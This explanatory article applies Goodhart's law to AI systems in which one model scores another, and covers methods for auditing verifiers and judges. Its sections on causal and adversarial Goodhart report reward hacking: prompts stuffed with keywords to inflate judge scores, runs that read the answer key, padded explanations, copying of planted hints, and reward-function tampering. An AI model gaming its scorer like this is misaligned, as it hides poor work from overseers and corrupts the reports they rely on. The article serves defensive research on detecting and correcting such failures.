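# Regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart where one AI component scores another

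## Four ways a score stops tracking the goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a version of the point in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. In AI, the problem arises wherever one component of a system scores another's output and the system acts on the score. The score can rise while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. At least four mechanisms can cause this, and a fix for one may do nothing against another.

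Suppose a system teaches school mathematics. A language model, the generator, writes sixteen worked solutions to a word problem. A second language model, the judge, scores each solution from 0 to 100. The system passes the highest-scoring solution to a third model, the lesson writer, which turns it into a page for the student. The designers want pages that a careful teacher would give a high mark.

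The generator here is the producer, the component whose output gets a score, and the judge is the scorer. A scorer can also be a reward model (a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer), a verifier or a suite of software tests. The interface is the point where the producer's output reaches the scorer and the score determines what happens next. U is the score, and V is the output's actual value to the whole system.

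Optimization pressure is how hard the system pushes for a high U. Best-of-n, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, applies more pressure as n grows. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to make high-scoring solutions more likely, can apply much more. The kind of pressure also matters. Selection picks among existing outputs, while intervention changes an output or its surroundings to raise the score.

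Interfaces of this kind have failed in practice. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) used language models as judges for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges that are given instructions but no examples. The judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions that contained no exotic tricks. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites earlier work by Krumdick and colleagues in which judges without a reference answer had trouble recognising correct answers to questions they could not answer themselves.

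### What the score ought to track

It is tempting to let V be the quality of the solution taken alone. In a system of several parts that is too narrow, because a fine solution that the lesson writer garbles is worth little to the student. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, a framework that trains a separate local scorer for each component, define a property that they call local-global alignment. Let x be the input, y an output of the component, and R the result of the whole system, here the teacher's mark for the page. V(x, y) is then the expected value of R given y, with all the downstream components configured as they are now. The score has the property if, for every x and any two candidate outputs y₁ and y₂,

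U(x, y₁) ≥ U(x, y₂) implies V(x, y₁) ≥ V(x, y₂).

Wu and colleagues estimate V by simulation. They hold the candidate output fixed, run the downstream components repeatedly and average the results.

The condition concerns only order, so a judge that gives every solution twenty points too many can still satisfy it. But it is very demanding about ties. Because the implication runs both ways, two outputs with the same score must have equal V, so a pass/fail test suite meets the condition only if all passing outputs are equally good. Real scorers violate the condition on some pairs. One way to measure this is selection error, which here means the probability that the scorer gives the worse of two outputs the higher score.

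The phrase "as they are now" matters as well. Suppose the judge scores a neat algebraic solution above a plodding arithmetical one, and the lesson writer leaves out a line whenever it condenses algebra. The judge may be right that the algebraic solution is better and still send the student the worse page. With a better lesson writer, the same two scores could rank the solutions correctly.

If the condition held for every output the system might meet, the output with the highest U would also have the highest V, however strong the pressure. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the ways a score fails under pressure into four variants. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave a simple model of each variant, in which the metric M and goal G correspond to U and V.

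### Regressional Goodhart

The simplest model is U = V + X, where U is the score, V is the true quality and X is normally distributed random noise. An output with a very high score probably has both a high V and a high X. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for noise as well as quality, and the winner's V is predictably lower than its U.

Suppose V averages 60 across the generator's solutions with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge's errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 10. On average, half of any advantage in score is then noise. The best of sixteen solutions scores about 85 on average, but its expected V is only about 72.5. That is still about twelve points better than a random draw, and the system's designers go wrong only if they treat the score of 85 as the solution's V.

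The highest-scoring output is still the best choice when the noise has this shape, but it may not be with other kinds of noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which V has a variance of 1 and the score is V plus or minus 10 with equal odds. A score of 10 then almost certainly means a V near 0, and a score of −8 means a V near 2, so the lower score marks the better output. Correcting for this requires knowing how the noise arises, which the ranking alone does not show.

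Large, rare errors are worse still. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of hard optimization depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and long tails make the strong form more likely. At the mathematics interface, once the system draws enough solutions to find the nonsense a judge rewards, a judge that is off by a few points on every solution harms the student less than one that is nearly always exact but occasionally gives nonsense full marks.

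Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces some of it.

### Extremal Goodhart

Designers check a scorer against the goal on some range of outputs, usually ordinary ones. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes outputs beyond that range into a region where the relation between U and V no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen.

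One is model insufficiency, in which the scorer uses a simplified version of the true relation that is accurate only in the range its designers checked. Suppose the teacher's mark depends on the number of steps k in a solution as V = 50 + 6k − 0.4k², so that more steps help up to a point and then begin to overwhelm the student. The designers check solutions of two to five steps, where the judge's scores follow the straight line U = 54 + 3.2k and are never more than a point off. At fourteen steps the line gives 98.8, but the true mark is 55.6. The true relation is the same at fourteen steps as at five, but the judge leaves out the k² term, which is small for short solutions and large for long ones.

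*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores, shows how little a check on a narrow sample can guarantee. The developers tuned one judge on 15 directories until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same judge agreed 51.9% of the time. Only the sample changed, not the optimization pressure, so this is not itself a case of extremal Goodhart, but optimizing against the judge's scores can exploit this kind of gap.

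The other way is a change of regime, where the relation itself is different on the far side of some boundary a:

V = U + x where U ≤ a, and V = U + y where U > a.

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit and reads too low beyond it. The judge's boundary is plausibly the limit of its own mathematical ability. For example, it might be able to check the methods in solutions scoring below 90, where V is two points below U, but not the impressive methods in solutions scoring above 90, where V is forty points below U. No amount of data from below the boundary would reveal the larger gap, whereas a better-fitted scorer could in principle fix model insufficiency.

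*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, a forum essay that compares two lists of AI safety problems, classifies a well-known boat-racing example as change of regime. A program learning to play the game goes in circles, repeatedly hitting the same reward blocks, because this earns more points than finishing the course. The essay classifies unwanted side effects as model insufficiency. In those cases, the score doesn't depend on something that matters, such as whether a vase gets broken, so many outputs tie for the top score although few of them are good.

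Extremal Goodhart is awkward in practice because it comes without warning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the score may look sound everywhere under light optimization pressure, then fail abruptly when the pressure grows.

### Causal Goodhart

A solution that ends with a check of its own answer is more likely to be right than one that does not, so a judge may reasonably give it a higher score. If the designers then instruct the generator to end every solution with a successful check, the score (U) rises but the correctness of the solutions (V) does not improve, because the instruction affects U directly rather than through V.

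Manheim and Garrabrant draw three graphs of causal Goodhart. In each graph, arrows run from causes to their effects, and someone intervenes to set one of the variables.

| Where the intervention falls | Graph before it | Link between U and V afterwards | At the mathematics interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause X | V ← X → U | Only the leftover variation in each, which X does not explain | The designers force every solution to spell out all its steps, which had helped both the pages and the scores |
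| Intermediary X | V → X → U | None: the two become independent | The generator always adds a closing check that comes out |
| The score itself | V → U | None, for the outputs affected | The generator's code overwrites the file that holds the scores |

Intervening on a shared cause can help. Spelling out the steps, for example, may improve every page the student gets. But once every solution spells out its steps, the judge can no longer use that feature to tell good solutions from bad ones, so further selection on the score gains less than before. Intervening on an intermediary or on the score does not improve the solutions.

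Changing a separate cause of the score is similar to setting the score directly. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* writes this as V → U ← W, where V is the goal, U is the score, and W is anything that affects the score without involving the goal, such as the parameters of a reward function or the human feedback that trains it. In a small test environment called Rocks & Diamonds, an agent is supposed to deliver diamonds, but it can instead change the reward function so that rocks count too.

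Language-model systems provide plainer cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes self-improvement loops in which an optimizer rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's scores. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimizer changed the prompt so that every rationale began with a stock preamble full of them. This raised the scores without breaking any rule or adding any content. Some runs in the same loops found and read the answer key. The reported scores for those runs were 100% across six test suites, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs.

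Causal Goodhart requires somebody or something to intervene; a mistaken belief about causes is not enough. Manheim argues in a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, that if the system only selects, an error about the causal structure shows up as regressional or extremal Goodhart. Suppose the keywords turn up in solutions by chance and the judge overrates them. Best-of-sixteen will then favour solutions that contain them, and the keywords act as one more source of noise. If their effect on the score is distributed differently from the noise that the designers allowed for, the result is model insufficiency. The judge has the same flaw throughout, but the failure is causal only when an optimizer starts adding the keywords.

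Reinforcement learning falls partly on each side of this line. Each update favours some of the solutions the generator has just produced, which is selection, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution, which works similarly, as a form of selection pressure. But after thousands of updates, the generator may add a closing check to everything it writes, and training has then changed the outputs just as an instruction would have. It seems best to diagnose each feature separately. If the original generator already produced the feature at about the same rate, and the system only picks the outputs that have it, the failure comes from selection. If training has made the feature common regardless of whether the mathematics is right, the causal graphs apply.

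### Adversarial Goodhart

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, while causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal W and some understanding of how the system will use the score U. The agent makes high U correlate with high W, and U then stops correlating with the intended goal V.

Suppose an outside supplier provides the generator and has tuned it to get solutions accepted using as little computation as possible. The judge checks the layout and the last line more closely than the middle steps. A generator that wasn't tuned for acceptance would make errors in the middle steps at some ordinary rate, and the student would occasionally lose a few points because the judge missed them. The supplier's generator works carefully on the layout and the last line but guesses the middle steps, so most of its errors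 fall where the judge is less likely to catch them.

Manheim and Garrabrant split the adversarial variant by whether the agent already has its goal or acquires it from the scorer's reward. The second case is illustrated by the (possibly legendary) story of a bounty on cobras that led people to breed them. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) describes electricity markets that set prices by a known optimization procedure. A power plant's owner can push prices in its own favour by timing maintenance cleverly, as the energy company Enron legally did. This works because the owner knows in advance what the procedure will do.

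The second agent can arise inside the system. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of programs is bound to include some that follow adversarial strategies, so a designer can create an adversary unintentionally. They also describe how hard it is to get a subsystem to do a task, rather than convince the wider system that it is doing the task, when the subsystem cannot hold the system's whole goal. Every orchestrator that accepts a sub-agent's work on the basis of a score faces some version of this difficulty.

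Several agents can also do damage together without any of them being hostile. In what Manheim calls accidental steering, each agent pushes the system by less than a, the distance to the boundary, but the pushes add up to more than a. For example, three sub-agents might each add a few steps to the same solution. No single agent's steps would take the solution out of the judge's range, but together they take it well outside. This is extremal Goodhart with several causes, so an investigator would not find one agent responsible.

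### How the four overlap

The variants often occur together, and one flaw can cause all four. If a judge overrates certain keywords, the error is regressional noise under light selection and becomes a causal failure once an optimizer inserts them. It becomes extremal when the solutions are so crowded with keywords that no teacher could use them, because nobody has checked the judge on outputs like these. It becomes adversarial when an agent with its own goal uses the keywords to hide poor work. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb rather than a measured result, that the variants appear in a rough order as pressure grows: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Someone who has just fixed the noise in a score may therefore still face the other failures later.

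Some cases are hard to classify. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that seize control of their own reward signal, and leave open whether this is extremal Goodhart (the highest-scoring actions all lie in an odd cluster), causal Goodhart, or something else. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* classifies such tampering as causal Goodhart with little hesitation. The essay is less certain where regressional Goodhart ends and extremal begins, because a poor choice of model can produce systematic errors as well as random ones. It also does not give adversarial Goodhart a single place in its classification, since an adversary can exploit any gap between score and goal, whatever its cause.

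### Objections to the taxonomy

The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises three objections, the most substantial being that regressional Goodhart may not be Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are on average better at basketball across the whole range of heights, then height is an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selects on it and equally imperfect afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. On this view, the law should cover only failures beyond the irreducible error of an imperfect measure.

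Goodhart's own later work gives the objection some support. *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a predictor that learns from clean data and then meets people who manipulate its inputs at a known cost, which is very different from passive noise. A 2023 model cannot settle what Goodhart meant in 1975, but Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussion, so the objection is probably right about the history. An engineer whose best-of-sixteen winner disappoints still has to know whether noise accounts for the shortfall, whether or not that is called Goodhart's law.

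The post also argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful. Its author later accepted the category but wanted to divide it further, for instance by separating agents that corrupt the information the scorer receives from agents that follow a flawed incentive. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described this variant as less clear than the others. He also argued that multi-agent failures are ultimately single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If that is right, anyone who finds an adversary still has to identify which weakness in the score it is using.

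The remaining objection is that the list mixes two kinds of definition. Three of the variants are defined in terms of statistics and causes and the fourth in terms of agents, so nobody can show that the list is complete or that its entries don't overlap. The post's author came to accept this as the best anyone can realistically do.

Other researchers classify these failures differently. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram's arrows, the functions they represent, or the behavior of its random parts. In this scheme, extremal Goodhart is an error about a function and causal Goodhart is an error about arrows. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, use three causal structures of their own. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)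 sorts cases by what happens to the goal and its correlation with the measure as optimization continues, and deliberately leaves out the mechanism. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* argues that all such effects, from evolution to government, are a single phenomenon.

These schemes are mostly compatible with Garrabrant's, and for some purposes they are better. An owner who knows that an interface suffers from the strong form of Goodhart's law knows how worried to be, but not what to examine next. A correlation between U and V on past outputs doesn't show what to examine either, because, as *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues, it leaves open whether raising the measure will keep improving the goal as pressure increases.

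Garrabrant's variants are useful at an interface because each depends on something an investigator can change. To look for noise, the investigator rescores the winning outputs with a scorer whose errors are independent of the first scorer's. To look for extremal failures, the investigator increases the pressure and runs an audit at each level. An audit checks some outputs against the goal using a source independent of the scorer. To look for a causal failure, the investigator adds or removes one feature, such as the closing check, and checks whether U changes while V does not. An adversary's behaviour may depend on what it knows about the scoring, so to look for adversarial failures the investigator varies the producer's knowledge.

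## Getting evidence about the goal that does not come from the scorer

Each of the four tests compares the score with the goal, so each needs some independent evidence of V. That evidence is expensive. At the mathematics interface, somebody would have to pay a teacher to mark pages. The system's logs already hold thousands of solutions and scores, but Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that one cannot in general tell from the logs alone even whether there is a problem.

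### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier accepts each model response, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. Each response is also either correct or incorrect, but training does not use this information. An accepted error is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues call all accepted errors hacks, whether the model exploited a trick or made a mistake that the verifier missed.

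They assume that the verifier has no false negatives, meaning it accepts every correct response. Each response is then correct, an accepted error or a rejected error. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let q, the hacked share, be the fraction of accepted responses that are errors. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). Training raises p, and the reward is the same whether the increase comes from correct responses or accepted errors.

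An investigator cannot tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted any errors, even if the record includes every prompt, response, reward and version of the model's parameters, and anything one can calculate from these. Consider two training runs with the same verifier, starting model and random choices, where every accepted response is correct in one run and some are errors in the other. Both begin with the same prompt and response. The verifier gives the same reward in both, because its decision does not depend on which responses are truly correct, so the model gets the same update and produces the same next response. By induction, the records match at every step. If the random choices differ, the two records still have the same probability distribution. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off as often in the clean run as in the flawed one, however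 long the record is.

A monitor can know that some accepted responses are errors without knowing which ones. Suppose a labelling marks some accepted responses as correct and the rest as errors. Reversing every label gives a second labelling, and both fit the record. Because the two disagree about every accepted response, any verdict the monitor gives on a response is wrong under one of them. Its chance of error on that response is therefore at least one half under at least one labelling.

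The same reversal applies to attempts to reduce the errors without finding them. Moya and colleagues define selective control as lowering the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct responses. An update that lowers the errors under one labelling lowers the correct responses under the reversed one, so no method that relies on the record can guarantee selective control. This includes a common safeguard, a penalty on KL distance, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. If that distance is K, the probability of an accepted error cannot have changed by more than √(K/2). A small K therefore stops a model that began with few errors from producing many, but it does not favour correct responses over errors.

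These limits apply to guarantees, so a particular monitor may still do well on a particular task. Anyone who knows arithmetic can rule out a labelling that marks a solution as correct when it depends on 7 × 8 = 54, and a language model that checks the working may do so too. But that evidence comes from knowledge of mathematics, which is not in the record. For the same reason, a second judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Dropping the assumption about false negatives does not remove the limits, because it only adds labellings that fit the record.

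### How the hacked share grows

Moya and colleagues also derived the conditions under which q increases. They treat training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let g, h and r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Each gradient points in the direction that makes its group more likely most quickly. The odds of an error among accepted responses are q/(1 − q), and the logarithm of these odds changes at the rate

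p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − r) + q‖h − g‖²].

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The term q‖h − g‖² is the hack bias. Accepted errors also earn reward, so training reinforces them in proportion to their share. This term is never negative, and it increases with q if nothing else changes, so a feedback loop is possible. The term (h − g)·(g − r) is the leakage from correctness to hacks. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. At the mathematics interface, for example, the generator may learn to end every solution with a clearly stated answer. This separates good solutions from rejected ones, but it may help confident wrong solutions even more. Leakage can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share falls.

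A growing hacked share does not always reduce correctness immediately, since acceptance may rise fast enough to compensate. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the hacked share, correctness falls when p times the growth rate of q exceeds (1 − q) times the growth rate of p. Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated problem small enough for exact calculation, in which the verifier initially accepts two thirds of responses. With an initial hacked share of 0.1, acceptance and correctness rose together, and with 0.5 correctness fell from the start. With 0.3 correctness rose at first and then fell, so an audit early in that run would have missed the later decline. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, so the starting hacked share is not enough to predict the outcome.

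### What audits add

Moya and colleagues gave Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, a digit-replacement task. The model uses a table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, producing a twelve-digit answer. The verifier checks only the last two digits. Each prompt also contains a hint that ends in the right two digits but has a mistake earlier, so if the model copies the hint, the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

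After preliminary training on examples of all three groups, the verifier accepted 69.5% of the model's answers to test prompts, and 30.5% of the answers were correct. Moya and colleagues then ran twenty rounds of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with others for the same prompt. Acceptance rose to 99.4% and correctness fell to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

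Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in which accepted errors become more likely, and then push the model the other way. A simple version of this correction can also suppress correct responses, because correct responses and accepted errors depend on the same parameters. Their projected audit correction first removes the part of the push that lies along the direction of rising acceptance, so the correction does not immediately change how fast acceptance grows. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, any probability that the correction takes from accepted errors goes to accepted correct responses. The assumption about false negatives matters most here, because if the verifier rejects some correct responses, the model may lose those even while accepted errors decline.

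The guarantee requires the audits to include every accepted error that the model has any chance of producing, throughout training. A fixed list of audited outputs is unlikely to achieve this for a real language model. Partial coverage can still be enough if the audited errors push the model in roughly the same direction as all the errors would. Random audits give the right direction on average, as long as every accepted response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited and each error found is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

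The correction must also be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull toward errors. Under a further assumption about its strength, Moya and colleagues show that the hacked share at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)),

where λ is the size of the correction, κ is a lower limit on its effectiveness and D is an upper limit on the verifier's pull. The original errors fade, but as long as the pull persists the bound allows some to remain.

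In the digit task, projected correction brought correctness to 97.2% when Moya and colleagues audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Auditing a quarter took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection mattered less than the audits. With full auditing, the simple correction finished at 98.4%, but projection improved correctness faster. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

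Seventy-two audits is encouragingly few, but the task was favourable. The labels were exact, and one planted shortcut was available in every prompt, so an audited error probably helped reveal most of the others. A judge that accepts dozens of unrelated kinds of wrong solution would probably need many more audits.

### Auditing the scorer before training

The audits in the digit task found errors as the model made them, but someone choosing a scorer would like to know its weaknesses earlier. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) audited a set of scorers before any training and then trained a model on each one.

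This required a task in which they could calculate V exactly, so they chose access policies, the rules that decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's tool call. Each call has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and these can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination and list each minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The producer, a language model with 4 billion parameters, writes a short explanation of a decision. An explanation has a high true reward if it cites the features that mattered and few others.

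Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of flawed scorer, each with one deliberate defect:

- The outcome-only scorer checks whether the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency scorer checks whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only scorer checks whether the explanation includes the features that mattered, also with no penalty for extras.
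- The noisy scorer randomly flips its record of whether the explanation cites each feature.
- The stale scorer works from a policy with one rule missing.
- The coarse scorer cannot distinguish between certain related features.
- The LLM judge uses a language model to identify which features the explanation cites.

The audit needs no producer, because Arunkumar and colleagues used templates to write the explanations. For each of 60 contexts, they wrote six types: one that cites exactly the right features, one that cites half of them, one that cites all ten features, one that cites only distractors, one that gives just the decision, and one that gives the wrong decision. The templates determine which features each text cites, so the true reward of every text is known.

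This probe grid gives two measures of a scorer, its selection error and its gap sign. A tie between two texts counts as half an error. The gap sign is the sign of the average difference U − V, which is positive for optimistic scorers and negative for pessimistic ones.

The outcome-only scorer had a selection error of 0.504 on the main probe grid, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations mostly state the same decision. The table shows results from repeating the audit on the training tasks, along with the true reward after 150 training steps. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Two runs with the exact reward finished at 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

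| Outcome | Scorer | Selection error | Average U − V | Final true reward (by run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Padding | Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Starvation | Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Dilution | Noisy, 15% flipped | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| No harm | Stale | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| No harm | Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
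| No harm | LLM judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Padding, a causal failure, means citing extra features to raise the score. At the end of one run, the sufficiency scorer gave 0.940 to explanations whose true reward was 0.667. A typical explanation from late in the run cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and got a full score from the sufficiency scorer but 0.55 from the exact one. The explanations did not get longer, so checking their length would not have revealed the problem.

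Starvation happened because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and so got the same outcome-only score. The training method, like GRPO, learns from differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. In 137 of the 150 steps there were no differences and therefore no update, and true reward drifted slightly below its starting value.

Random noise caused dilution, wasting training without steering it toward any particular trick. True reward finished at 0.821 when the scorer flipped 5% of its records and at 0.641 when it flipped 30%. The stale scorer did no harm because it still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, even though its scores ended up more than 0.3 too low on average.

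The LLM judge is the most relevant case for many interfaces. At the start of training it overrated the model's explanations, scoring them 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit found a low selection error and a slightly negative gap, which suggested otherwise, and the trained model did as well as those trained on the exact reward. However, this was a single run, and the judge only had to identify citations. A judge that decides for itself whether a solution is good can make more kinds of error.

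### How far the audit predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these results. If damage is the true reward lost relative to training on the exact reward, then

damage ≈ β × selection error × fraction of steps that produce an update.

The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of about 2.3. Their explanation is that an optimistic scorer rewards a bad behaviour the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good behaviour. The fraction of useful steps depends on more than the scorer, so predicting starvation requires a short pilot run as well as the audit.

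The ratio is easy to misread. The sufficiency scorer and the 15% noisy scorer had similar selection errors and did similar total damage, but the sufficiency scorer did it in about 60% as many updates.

The researchers then repeated the work in different software, with two base models and several training set-ups, and found the same ordering. Training on the sufficiency scorer reduced true reward in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven, while the stale and coarse scorers again did little or no harm. The asymmetry between optimistic and pessimistic scorers also recurred, with a ratio of 3.2, although the 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5.

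The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency scorer had caused average damage of 0.218 in the original runs, but it caused between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters did not explain the change. The producer's ability did make a difference in one comparison, where giving Phi-3.5-mini more preliminary training increased the damage from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087. A trial with a weak producer may therefore make a scorer look safer than it is.

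This kind of audit is a reasonable way to choose between scorers and anticipate the type of failure, but it cannot predict how much quality a system will lose. All the trained models were also small, with about 4 billion parameters.

Few teams have an exact oracle, but they can still build test cases with known answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) does this by transforming reference answers. The verifier is certainly wrong if it rejects an answer whose meaning was preserved or accepts one whose meaning was changed. The designers of the mathematics system could take solutions that a teacher has approved, corrupt one middle step in each, and see how often the judge scores the corrupted version at least as high as the original. This estimates selection error only for the mistakes the designers thought of. To measure how often the judge accepts the mistakes the generator really makes, they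 need a sample of the generator's own solutions.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

The auditor should judge V itself. At the mathematics interface, the auditor should mark both the solution and the finished page, without seeing the judge's score. Most of the sample should be accepted outputs, since the aim is mainly to find errors the judge accepted, but it should include a few rejected ones to check for false negatives. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of this type, in which an expert examined 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs. Two of the accepted outputs were wrong, an error rate of 2%, though with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Two of the rejected outputs were right.

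Audits should oversample high-scoring outputs because the system is most likely to use them. Gui, Shao and colleagues analyse this for best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* (2026). Let u be an output's position in the score ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner's position then has the probability density n·u^(n−1). With n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of outputs. With the sixteen solutions at the mathematics interface, about half come from the top 4%, so a random sample of 100 solutions would contain only about four from that top 4%, which supplies half the lessons.

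In reinforcement learning, too, scorer errors matter most among the highest-scoring outputs. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that when training uses a KL penalty, the effect of an error grows exponentially with the score. In their calculations, a scorer that reversed the order of the best outputs looked acceptable under light training, but performance collapsed with further training. A scorer that ranked only the top 10% correctly did nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL distance.

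In public collections of scored responses, Gui and colleagues found few failures at the top of the ranking, all of them in code generation. But when such failures exist, they affect the system's output directly, and a uniform sample will contain few of them.

The simplest solution is to audit the winners. A team that also wants estimates for other values of n can sample the whole range of scores at unequal rates, for example auditing half of the top tenth and one in fifty of the rest. Each audited output then counts as two in the top tenth and as fifty elsewhere, the same inverse weighting that Moya and colleagues use. Very low rates make the estimate unstable because a few outputs get very large weights, and a rate of zero leaves part of the range unexamined.

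Outputs that passed only after many attempts also deserve extra attention, because they are more likely to be wrong (*Mining or Synthesis?*, 2026). Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution and 5% of incorrect ones. On a problem where it accepts half of the generator's solutions, about 5% of the accepted ones are errors. On a problem where it accepts only one in sixteen, about 79% of the accepted ones are errors, because the generator hardly ever solves the problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* also found that LLM judges underestimated the verifier's false positives, so another LLM may be a poor auditor for these cases.

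A small first audit can show where to focus a larger one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of software tests, sampled a model's outputs once before training. The errors that the tests accepted in that sample predicted where training would later reward errors, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 across three model families. Eighteen test suites accounted for about half the problem. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly proposes having an LLM judge score every output while people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts them poorly.

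Auditors also make mistakes. If 1% of accepted solutions are wrong and a teacher mistakenly fails 2% of the good ones, about two thirds of the reported failures will be false alarms. A second teacher should therefore check the reported failures and some of the passes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates if the human's mistakes are independent of the judge's, given the true answer. If the same tidy layout misleads both the teacher and the judge, their mistakes are not independent, and more labels from the same teacher will not help.

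### How many audits to run

The number of audits depends on how rare an error the team needs to detect. If a fraction ε of accepted outputs are errors, the chance that n independent random audits all miss them is (1 − ε)^n. Keeping this chance at or below δ requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

a formula that *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses to plan audits. For δ = 0.05 it comes to roughly 3/ε.

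Suppose the designers of the mathematics system want a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of the winning solutions are wrong. They need to audit at least ln(1/0.05) / ln(1/0.99) = 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1 winners, which rounds up to 299. If the teacher finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 1%. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Fifty audits with no errors would give a limit of 5.8%.

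Rarer errors take many more audits to detect, with 2,995 needed for an error rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that produces harmful outputs at this rate would pass a 313-prompt safety test with no failures 73.1% of the time.

Good targeting can reduce the number of audits needed. If errors occur only among the tenth of winners that took the most attempts, an overall rate of 0.1% is a rate of 1% within that tenth, and 299 audits there are enough. But if the designers are wrong about where the errors occur, a clean result is no evidence about the other nine tenths. Checking several groups separately takes more audits in each, because every extra group is another chance to miss something. To keep the total risk of a miss at 5% across ten groups, the designers would need 528 audits per group to detect a 1% rate.

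These figures assume a random sample whose size was fixed in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same calculation for false alarms in detecting AI-written text. It warns that stopping early because of the results requires a different method, and that items with a shared origin may not be independent. Ten solutions to the same word problem may all contain the same mistake, so the designers should draw their 299 winners from 299 different problems.

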